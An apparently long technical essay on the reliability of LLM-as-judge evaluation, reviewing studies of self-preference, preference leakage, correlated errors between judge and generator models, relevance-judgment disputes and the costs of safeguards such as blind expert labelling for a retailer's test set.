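GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between the students. Their leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from the two teachers in the contest:

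leakage = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The published score averages this over the two students. If GPT-4o gave its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gave that same student 40%, each judge would favor its own student, and the score would be (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

With Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern. Both large scores involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may rate answers similarly. If so, replacing one with the other as judge would do little to remove the bias, even though different companies made them.

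For GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, the score shrank as the judge became a more distant relative of the teacher:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

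Leakage also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student trained directly on the teacher's answers, 5.2% when it trained on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when it only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with other training data, leakage rose with the share of teacher answers, and they found no safe threshold.

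The judges seemed to favour their students without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so their answers did differ in detectable ways. Leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

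Warning GPT-4 in the prompt did not reduce its bias toward a student's answers. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a student's answer than wrongly rejected one. The gap was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with the warning, and 7.3 after they adjusted the judge's scores using a separate held-out set.

The retailer can't detect this loop with its 50 held-out cases, because experts wrote the answers in them. To detect it, the retailer would need experts to label some of the target model's own answers.

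### Are the model's own answers simply better?

Much of this evidence doesn't rule out that a judge is right to prefer its own answers, since a strong model often writes better answers than its rivals. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) adjusts for this by subtracting a "gold" judgment of the answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. However, the gold judgments come from a panel of other models, which may have their own biases.

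Self-preference is easier to isolate on questions with a known correct answer. A judge should prefer its own answer when that answer is right and the rival's is wrong, so the preference is undeserved only when it picks its own wrong answer over a right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this test can exaggerate self-preference. A model that got a question wrong probably found it hard, and it may also be guessing when it judges the answers. A guessing judge would choose its own wrong answer half the time even if it had no bias toward its own answers.

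As a control, for each question the judge had answered incorrectly, they also asked it to compare another model's wrong answer with the same correct answer. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 35% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference.

On a reading test with known answers, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often, so its self-preference was −7.6 points. Controlling for this baseline reduced Llama 4 Scout's self-preference from 35.3% to 6.5 points, which was still statistically significant. Across nine datasets, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

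Some of the remaining bias was large. On AlpacaEval, the excess was around zero for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models, 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. Small judges may mostly be guessing, while larger ones have real preferences. But AlpacaEval has no answer key, so three models voted on which answer was worse.

A judge's scores may also depend on what it is told about an answer's author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. When quality was equal, labeling an answer as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The retailer should therefore keep model names out of the judge's prompt.

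The quality objection weakens the case that judges favour their own outputs, but it doesn't make the retailer's pass rate more reliable. Self-preference mainly distorts comparisons between models, and the pass rate can be wrong without it if the judge and the target model share an error. A judge that misapplies the rule on faulty goods, for example, will accept the same mistake from itself and from every other model. Roytburg and colleagues' control would rightly show no self-preference, but the pass rate would still be too high for every model that made the mistake.

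### The dispute over search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about circularity for longer than most. Their evaluations rely on relevance judgments, which record whether each document answers a given query. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, trained assessors make these judgments over several weeks. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned that a model that judged the documents it had retrieved would receive an inflated score, "possibly with perfect performance".

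The temptation to automate relevance judgments is strong. *UMBRELA* (2024), an open-source tool that makes them with a language model, rests partly on the argument that models may do better than assessors who don't understand what a searcher wants. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay (2024) used it on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams and found that it ranked them much as human assessors did. Upadhyay concluded that automatic judgments can replace fully manual ones.

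Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, objects on principle that deciding whether a document is relevant is exactly what a search engine does, so a model good enough to judge the results could produce them. The judge's answer key also limits how well a system can score, because a system loses credit for any relevant document the key has missed. A new model that is better than the judge can look worse than an old one, much as in the reversed ranking Dorner and colleagues described.

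Human answer keys are a ceiling too, as Soboroff says, but that ceiling is the human judgment the system is meant to serve. Soboroff also allows an exception for a judge that knows more than the systems it scores, for example because it has learned from human judgments on the same topics. The retailer's judge has some of this advantage because its prompt contains the experts' rules and examples, but it loses the advantage if the target model gets the same prompt.

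Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined the same TREC data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between human and automatic rankings, τ was 0.89 over all the systems but 0.51 among the top 20, so the two rankings disagreed on about one pair in four of those top systems. Much of the high overall figure came from weak systems that any method could identify.

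One team had deliberately used a language model's relevance judgments to order its results. It came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human ranking. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar by having UMBRELA reorder each system's results before scoring them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's judgments but 0.68 to 0.72 by human judgments. The correlation between the two rankings (τ) fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, and was −0.40 among the top five.

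The −0.40 is weaker evidence than the inflated scores because it comes from only five systems and 27 queries judged by people. Five systems make ten pairs, and the rankings agreed on three and disagreed on seven. In the same simulation, reordering the results with UMBRELA consistently improved them according to the human judgments. Every team therefore has a reason to build UMBRELA into its search engine, and once they have, its scores are little help in identifying the best engine.

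The retailer would create the same loop if its customer-service system drafted several replies and sent the one its judge scored highest. The replies might well improve, but the judge's pass rate would rise faster than their quality because the system would also select bad replies that the judge wrongly passes.

I find both sides of the dispute partly right.

Upadhyay found that the automatic judgments ranked a wide range of ordinary systems well. But they are least reliable for comparing the best systems and for evaluating any system built with the judge's help.

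### A test with a natural control

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later found this loop in real submissions. In *DoGMaTiQ*, they built a tool that checks whether a long report covers the important facts. A model reads the source documents and writes question-and-answer pairs, called nuggets, and a report scores points for each nugget it covers. They applied the tool to reports from 59 systems on 16 topics and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human-written nuggets.

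Ten of the 59 systems used Crucible, a report writer that generates nuggets with a Llama model and builds the report around them. When Llama also wrote the nuggets used for scoring, these ten systems formed a cluster with highly inflated scores, and τ with the human-nugget ranking was 0.319. The cluster disappeared and τ was 0.734 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the nuggets instead.

The inflated cluster is good evidence of circularity, but removing it may not explain the whole rise in τ. Claude may also have written better nuggets, and the researchers noticed that Llama's were less tailored to the person requesting the report. Against a fully manual evaluation, in which people also decided which nuggets each report covered, τ was 0.505 with either model, although Claude did better at ordering the top systems. The researchers expect that running Crucible with Claude would create a new cluster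 under Claude's nuggets, but they didn't run this experiment, which would separate the two explanations.

### Can calibration break the circle?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that no amount of calibration can solve the problem. They call it "semantic laundering" when a system treats a model's guess as an established fact because the guess arrived through a trusted channel, such as a software tool. Something similar happens to a variant label when the generator's guess enters a spreadsheet column headed "correct answer".

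Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The system treats statements from its main model and from its tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if the tool is another language model.
3. Statements from models can influence which claims the system accepts.

A model's claim can therefore gain support from another model's claim without anyone checking either claim against the world. A better model doesn't help, because it still produces claims rather than observations. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that using one model to judge another is unsound unless the system keeps claims separate from observations, and that calibrating the judge can't change this.

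The theorem is valid, but its conclusion adds little to its assumptions. If a system counts models' opinions as observations, it will end up using opinions as evidence for other opinions. The argument still applies to a team that calibrates its judge against another model's labels, and it explains why 1,000 such labels can be less useful than 50 from experts.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument doesn't apply to calibration with fresh human labels. They define a step as adding support for a claim if it brings in new observations or a validated rule of inference, such as a mathematical derivation. An expert's label is a new observation when the expert reads the answer and labels it without seeing the judge's verdict. The Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI++ are mathematical derivations. A pass rate corrected with expert labels therefore has support from outside the models, and its margin of error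 shows how much.

The retailer wants to know whether its answers follow the shop's policy as its experts understand it, so the evaluation is trying to measure the experts' considered judgment, even though a sceptic could call their labels only another opinion. Soboroff makes a point similar to the sceptic's in calling an assessor's judgment a prediction. Experts can make mistakes, but those mistakes don't come from the generator or the judge as long as the experts label blind.

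Fresh labels only provide evidence about the kinds of case they include. Suppose 2% of customers' questions concern faulty sale items, and the retailer draws 50 questions at random for its experts to label. There is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of the 50 concerns a faulty sale item. If that happens, the judge's agreement with the experts will be the same whether or not it applies the rule on faulty sale items correctly.

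## Errors that judge and generator share even when they are different models

Expert labels prevent circular evaluation, but they cover only a few cases. A cheaper check is to have a different model label the 1,000 variants and keep only those where it agrees with the generator. Whether this works depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose the generator mislabels 100 of the 1,000 variants, and the judge labels 90% of the 1,000 correctly, which is better than the retailer's real judge. If their errors are independent, the judge agrees with 810 of the 900 correct labels. It also agrees with 10 of the 100 wrong ones, because when the only labels are pass and fail, two wrong labels for the same variant always match. The filter keeps the 820 variants on which the judge and generator agree, and only 10 of them have wrong labels.

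Now suppose the judge still makes 100 mistakes, but 80 of them fall on variants that the generator also mislabelled. The judge then agrees with 880 of the generator's correct labels and 80 of its wrong ones.

| | Independent errors | 80 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels kept | 810 | 880 |
| Wrong labels kept | 10 | 80 |
| Agreement between the models | 82% | 96% |
| Share of kept labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

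In the second case, the filter barely improves on the original 10% error rate. A team that looked only at agreement would still prefer the second pair of models. If the models share x mistakes, the filter keeps 800 + 2x variants, so each additional shared mistake raises agreement and leaves one more wrong label in the set.

High agreement can also be a good sign. Two models that each mislabel only 2% of cases, independently, would agree 96% of the time too (0.98² + 0.02²). To tell these situations apart, the retailer needs expert labels to measure how often each model is wrong. Tang and Qu found that model reviewers tend to reject hard cases along with bad ones, so the filter can also make the test set easier.

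### How to measure shared errors

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Two models that are each 95% accurate will agree on at least 90% of pass/fail cases even if they never make the same mistake.

One alternative is to correlate the errors themselves. For each model, the evaluator writes 1 for every case it gets wrong and 0 for every case it gets right, then calculates the correlation between the two columns:

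φ = (share both get wrong − e₁ × e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates. In the example with 80 shared errors, φ is (0.08 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.78. It is 0 when the errors are independent.

Error consistency takes the same form as Cohen's kappa. It compares how often the two models are both right or both wrong with how often their accuracies alone would predict:

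(0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78

The two measures give the same result here because both models have the same error rate. With more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, so some studies count how often models that are both wrong choose the same one. The retailer can't use that measure because pass/fail labels allow only one wrong answer, so the figure is always 100%.

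For a panel of k judges, the error correlations can be converted into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

The design effect applies to judges as it does to variants. The generator and judge with 80 shared errors count as 2 / 1.78 ≈ 1.1 effective votes. As a panel grows, its effective votes approach 1 divided by the mean correlation, so at a mean correlation of 0.4 a panel of any size has at most 2.5. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate they are, so one good judge can still be more accurate than a large panel of poor ones.

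### The same wrong answers across hundreds of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. Their largest datasets came from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. The other had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

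Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

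Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a target model answers 60 correctly, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own. If the target model gives the judge's wrong answer on a third of those 15 questions, the judge marks 55 + 5 = 60 answers correct, which happens to be the target model's true score. If it gives the judge's wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge marks 64 correct. A stronger target model has fewer mistakes to share with the judge and, as Dorner and colleagues showed, loses credit on questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

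These judges only compared other models' choices with their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied something closer to ordinary judging. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once as multiple choice and once requiring a written answer. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's similarity to each of nine judges. Their measure extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the models' output probabilities. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

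Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve high scores. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen 2.5 7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

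The lower range is the better guide to the size of the effect, but it still shows only a correlation. Showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

They also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Replacing the judge and the generator with better models may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the two have in common.

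### Nine judges and about two votes

If judges made independent errors, a team could solve the problem by adding more judges. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority vote of independent voters, each right more often than chance, becomes more accurate as the group grows.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far LLM judges fall short of this ideal. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets about what a reader can infer from a short text. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as the truth. Kohli later added 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

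| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the mean correlation between the nine judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges whose errors were similarly correlated could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

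Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% on MNLI. Apart from one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation slightly, to 0.456.

Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same company than between judges from different companies (about 0.44 compared with 0.39). The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a different model family is therefore a weaker precaution against shared errors than it sounds.

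Panels still have some value. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the majority vote beat that average by 4.5 points. A team needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and without them it might pick a poor one.

A panel can sometimes beat its best member too, if it is trained to weight its judges differently for each answer. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used human-labelled examples to train the weighting of six small judges. Over 16 test conditions, the panel's rank correlation with human scores was about 0.04 higher than that of the best single judge. This gain is small, and it is not very secure because the first ten conditions alone were inconclusive.

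### Repeating the most confident mistakes

A judge built differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The paper compared Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments from human-labeled benchmarks.

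Seven of the nine sets of cases used mainly ordered rating scales. From each of these seven, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

LLM judges could often give the same wrong answer simply because they are all stricter than people, without sharing anything more specific. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same human label. From these rates, they expected only 50.3% of the verdicts to match Jev's errors. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, they expected 47.9% to match, but 86.5% did. Switching to each company's more expensive LLM hardly changed the result for Jev (94.8%).

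The 96% applies only to the most extreme errors. Over all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges repeated its answer 19 to 34 points more often than expected on six of the seven sets, and 9 points more on the other. But the extreme errors matter in practice, because a team short of time will accept the confident cases and send only the uncertain ones to a second judge. When the researchers simulated that arrangement with Jev and the three LLM judges, it saved money but never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

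### Are the shared errors really errors?

Models may also appear to share errors because the human labels are wrong, because the raters followed rules that nobody gave the models, or because some cases are hard for everyone. If the human label is wrong, the models may both be right, in which case their agreement does no harm. But if a case is so hard that the generator and the judge both get it wrong, the wrong label still passes the filter.

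Kim et al. and Goel et al. treated the benchmarks' answer keys as correct, so errors in the keys probably explain some of their results. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. This distorts the results most for accurate models. If 3% of a key's answers were wrong, those errors could account for up to 30% of the apparent mistakes of a model that scored 90%, but at most 6% of those of a model that scored 50%. Errors in the keys could therefore explain some of the apparent rise in shared mistakes among better models.

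Kohli's study has 100 human labels per item, so careless labelling affects it less. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Rao and Callison-Burch report unanimous and disputed cases separately. On the sets with several raters per case, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed, so uncertain labels could explain many of the repeated answers, but not those on cases where the raters were unanimous.

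Unstated conventions are harder to rule out. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, people rated English learners' essays on a five-level scale. Of their ratings, 36% were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4% for Jev and each of the three LLM judges. The human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the written criteria. The study's baseline allows for a judge's general strictness, but its data can't separate the effect of missing conventions from that of shared training or a reluctance to give top marks. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest showing the judges example essays for each level, or giving untrained people the same written criteria, but they did not run either experiment.

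Kohli's judges may have had a similar problem. When all nine were wrong on MNLI, about half of the confusions were cases where they saw a contradiction and most people didn't, so the models and the people may have defined "contradiction" differently. That difference can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was worth even fewer independent votes on RewardBench, which doesn't use that label.

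Moderate differences in difficulty produce less correlation than one might expect. Suppose two judges each get 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones wrong, and half the cases are hard. If their errors are otherwise independent, they will both be wrong on 1.64% of cases, which gives a correlation of only

(0.0164 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.07

Kohli tested whether item difficulty explains the correlation between judges' errors by shuffling each judge's errors among MNLI items with similar levels of human disagreement. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of it. Some items may be hard for models in general but not for people, but that would itself be a shared weakness.

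The other three studies control for difficulty less well than Kohli's. Goel and colleagues found that models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so high accuracy doesn't inflate their result, but their 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. Rao and Callison-Burch did not control for difficulty separately. The evidence for shared errors is strong, but the exact size of the overlap is uncertain.

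### When one model checks another's work

None of these four studies tested a judge on labels that a generator had attached to its own test cases. Most compared models that had separately answered or judged the same cases. Goel and colleagues' judges did grade other models' answers, but a plausible label may also sway a judge that sees it.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested solvers and checkers using 37 models and nine benchmarks with known answers. It measured how much more accurate the answers the checker accepted were than the solver's answers overall. In the retailer's example, this gain is 8.8 percentage points (from 90% to 98.8%) with independent errors and 1.7 points with 80 shared errors.

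The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family, shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, and was smallest when models checked themselves. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that six models all accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generators with 15 judges and found that judges rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger generators. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, whereas a strong model can make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

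Fake references show a similar pattern. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models can spot citations to papers that don't exist. The three models caught between 66% and 73% of the fakes that GPT-5.1 had written, which were harder to catch than fakes from any other source, even for the models from other developers. The models may share a blind spot, or GPT-5.1 may just write convincing fakes.

A judge's specificity therefore depends on whose mistakes it has to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss most of the errors its own generator tends to make. It concludes that evaluators should measure a judge's misses on the generator's errors, not on artificial ones. That rules out reusing the retailer's 0.72, which comes from answers that experts wrote.

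Models from different companies don't necessarily err more independently than models from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had several models judge 300 claims against the same evidence. Error consistency was 0.78 between the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B, but only 0.52 between the 27-billion and 9-billion versions of Qwen 3.5. The larger Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

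Many of these verdicts may reflect an unstated rule. Of the larger Qwen model's 141 wrong verdicts, 113 were "not enough information". One claim was that two named men had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The dataset's annotators and the smaller Qwen model labelled the claim as supported, while the larger Qwen model and Gemma labelled the evidence insufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that the prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the two larger models followed it more literally than the annotators had.

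This is consistent with the result from Lu and colleagues, which is an average over many pairs of models. A checker from another family is a better choice on average, but the two models in a particular pair can still share most of their errors.

### An agreement filter in practice

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a filter much like the retailer's. They generated 12,726 product descriptions, each with a claim about the product, such as its colour. The generator's label recorded whether the description supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. Twenty-one judges (seven models, each with three prompts) voted on every label.

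A majority of the judges agreed with the generator on 11,310 labels, which the team accepted without human review. An expert reviewed the other 1,416 and found that the generator had been wrong on 946. An expert also checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, all in cases where the judges had disagreed with each other. Adjusting for how often the judges were unanimous, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the accepted labels, about 270, were wrong. The filter and the expert's corrections reduced the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset from 9.5% to 2.1%.

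The expert could see the panel's label during the check, which may have hidden some errors. But a second annotator relabelled all 400 without seeing any earlier labels and agreed with the first on 395.

The published totals imply that the panel and the generator shared errors. The panel was wrong on about 4% of the cases the generator labelled correctly, but on about 35% of the cases the generator mislabelled. In about 22% of the mislabelled cases, the panel chose the same wrong label as the generator. Ambiguous descriptions may account for some of this overlap. The 22% is rough because it depends on only 12 overturned labels.

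If the retailer's judge repeated 22 of the generator's 100 mistakes, the filter would keep 844 variants, and 2.6% of their labels would be wrong. That is about twice the rate if the errors were independent, but far below the 8.3% if the judge repeated 80 mistakes. But checking whether a description mentions a colour is easier than applying a returns policy with exceptions, so the retailer shouldn't assume its judge would do as well.

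Scarinci and colleagues also report that their panel agreed with expert labels 95% of the time. They counted all 11,310 labels accepted without review as correct, and adjusting for the estimated errors among them lowers the figure to about 93%. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel scored higher than any single judge, unlike most of Kohli's panels. The comparison favours the panel, though, because its votes decided which labels the team accepted.

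The retailer could test its filter on a sample of accepted labels, as Amazon's team did. Its experts would label 100 randomly chosen variants that had passed the filter. On average, they would find about one wrong label if the judge's and generator's errors were independent, and about eight if the judge had repeated 80 of the generator's mistakes.

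## Safeguards against circularity and what each one costs

Amazon's team knew how well its filter worked only because an expert had checked 400 of the labels the filter accepted. Most safeguards need expert time like this. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, National University of Singapore, 2025) estimates that people spent 200 hours labelling model-written comments on students' computer programs. The paper's totals imply about 5,060 comments, or roughly two and a half minutes each. At that rate, an expert could label 200 of the retailer's answers in about eight hours, although reading a whole customer conversation may take longer.

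| Safeguard | Loop it breaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert cases written after the judge is frozen | A team revises the judge until it agrees with the test | New cases each time the judge changes |
| Blind expert labels on a random sample of answers | A model supplies the labels that validate the judge | About eight hours for 200 labels |
| Planted wrong labels | People approve labels that a model proposed | Review time spent on fake cases |
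| Answers a program can check | A model supplies the answer key | Writing and checking the program |
| Target models with a known fault | Judge and generator share an error | Extra model runs |
| Separate model families | A model favours itself or a relative | More models to run and maintain |
| Sending uncertain verdicts to people | None completely, but people decide the cases on which the judge hesitates | Possibly hundreds of labels |

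### Expert labels made without a model's help

The 50 held-out cases protect the retailer only while nobody uses them to choose between judges. Cases that experts write after the freeze are safer, because they didn't exist while the developer was revising the prompt. Experts can also write them to test rules that a random sample would rarely include. If 2% of questions concern faulty sale items, 200 random questions will include only about four of them, whereas 20 new cases on that rule would quickly expose a judge that gets it wrong. But experts write the answers in these cases too, so the judge may do worse on the target model's answers than on these.

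Blind expert labels on the target model's answers to the variants fill that gap. They reveal an error even when the generator, judge and target model all share it, because the experts apply the policy themselves. With 200 labels split evenly between good and bad answers, the part of the margin due to the judge's error rates falls from 16 points to about 8. If the judge's specificity is still 72%, the interval around it narrows from 52–86% to 63–80%.

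The retailer should label four random answers from every seed family, 200 in all. With a within-family correlation of 0.5, those labels give about as much information as 80 independent ones, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Labelling all 1,000 answers would only reduce that to 10 points. After the first 200 labels, neither a better judge nor more labelling makes the estimated pass rate much more precise, and the money is better spent on new seeds.

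### Planted errors and models with known faults

If people are reviewing proposed labels, the retailer can mix in 40 that it knows to be wrong. If the reviewers catch 20, their estimated catch rate is 50%, with an interval of 35% to 65%. After 60 clean checks, the upper bound on the share of bad variants is 9.7% if the catch rate is 50%, and about 14% if it is 35%.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, people caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that broke a rule, so a batch of obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. Many of the planted labels should be like the "fail" on a 20-day return. Someone also has to remove all the planted labels afterwards.

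In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) planted errors to test a model instead of people. They used a small model to decide whether a judge's complaint about a text described an error that human annotators had marked there. When they paired complaints with errors from unrelated texts, the model wrongly reported a match in only 3 of 598 pairs. The model therefore doesn't accept everything, but it could still be too lenient when the complaint and the error come from the same text. On news summaries, it accepted 96% of the complaints in one set of pairs, while a second model accepted 75%.

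Altering the target model tests the judge on a whole pattern of behaviour, as in Bloom's test with ten added quirks. The retailer could instruct a copy of its target model to refuse every return of a faulty sale item. If 60 of the 1,000 variants involve such an item, the pass rate should fall by up to six points. If the judge wrongly treats sale items as non-returnable, the pass rate will rise instead, which exposes the error without expert labels. Someone still has to confirm that the altered model follows its instructions. The test covers only rules that someone thought to test, and a flat refusal may be easier for a judge to catch than a subtle mistake.

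### Answers that a program or a reference can check

A program that calculates the right answer can't be biased toward a model or influenced by its opinions. Kumar and colleagues used this kind of program to score most of the revisions when they tested whether a judge's feedback improved a model's answers, because a second judge that shared the first one's errors would have counted those errors as improvements.

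A program still applies whatever rules its author chose. In the test generator that Gwiazda and colleagues built, one model-written template generates questions about whether a share price shows a strong trend. Its code combines three measures with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and compares the total with a threshold of 0.7. The arithmetic is exact, but a model chose the weights and the threshold, so the answer key depends on that model's judgment. An expert should therefore check the retailer's returns program line by line.

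Reference answers are cheaper but can mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues compared four ways of informing the same judge. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Questions with one correct answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| The source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
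| A reference answer | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

A news article has many acceptable summaries, and Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated a correct sentence as an error when the reference summary left it out. On the questions, the reference helps partly because a correct answer repeats it. The retailer could reasonably give its judge the correct decision, such as "refuse the return", but giving it a complete reference reply might lead it to fail good replies that are worded differently.

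### Showing the judge what the answer had to respect

A judge and a generator can also agree on a wrong answer because neither was given the document that contradicts it. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house and got an answer claiming that the retrieved passages didn't include this information. A judge given only the answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When given the passages as well, it pointed to the price range in the first passage.

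Paying for a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 factual claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

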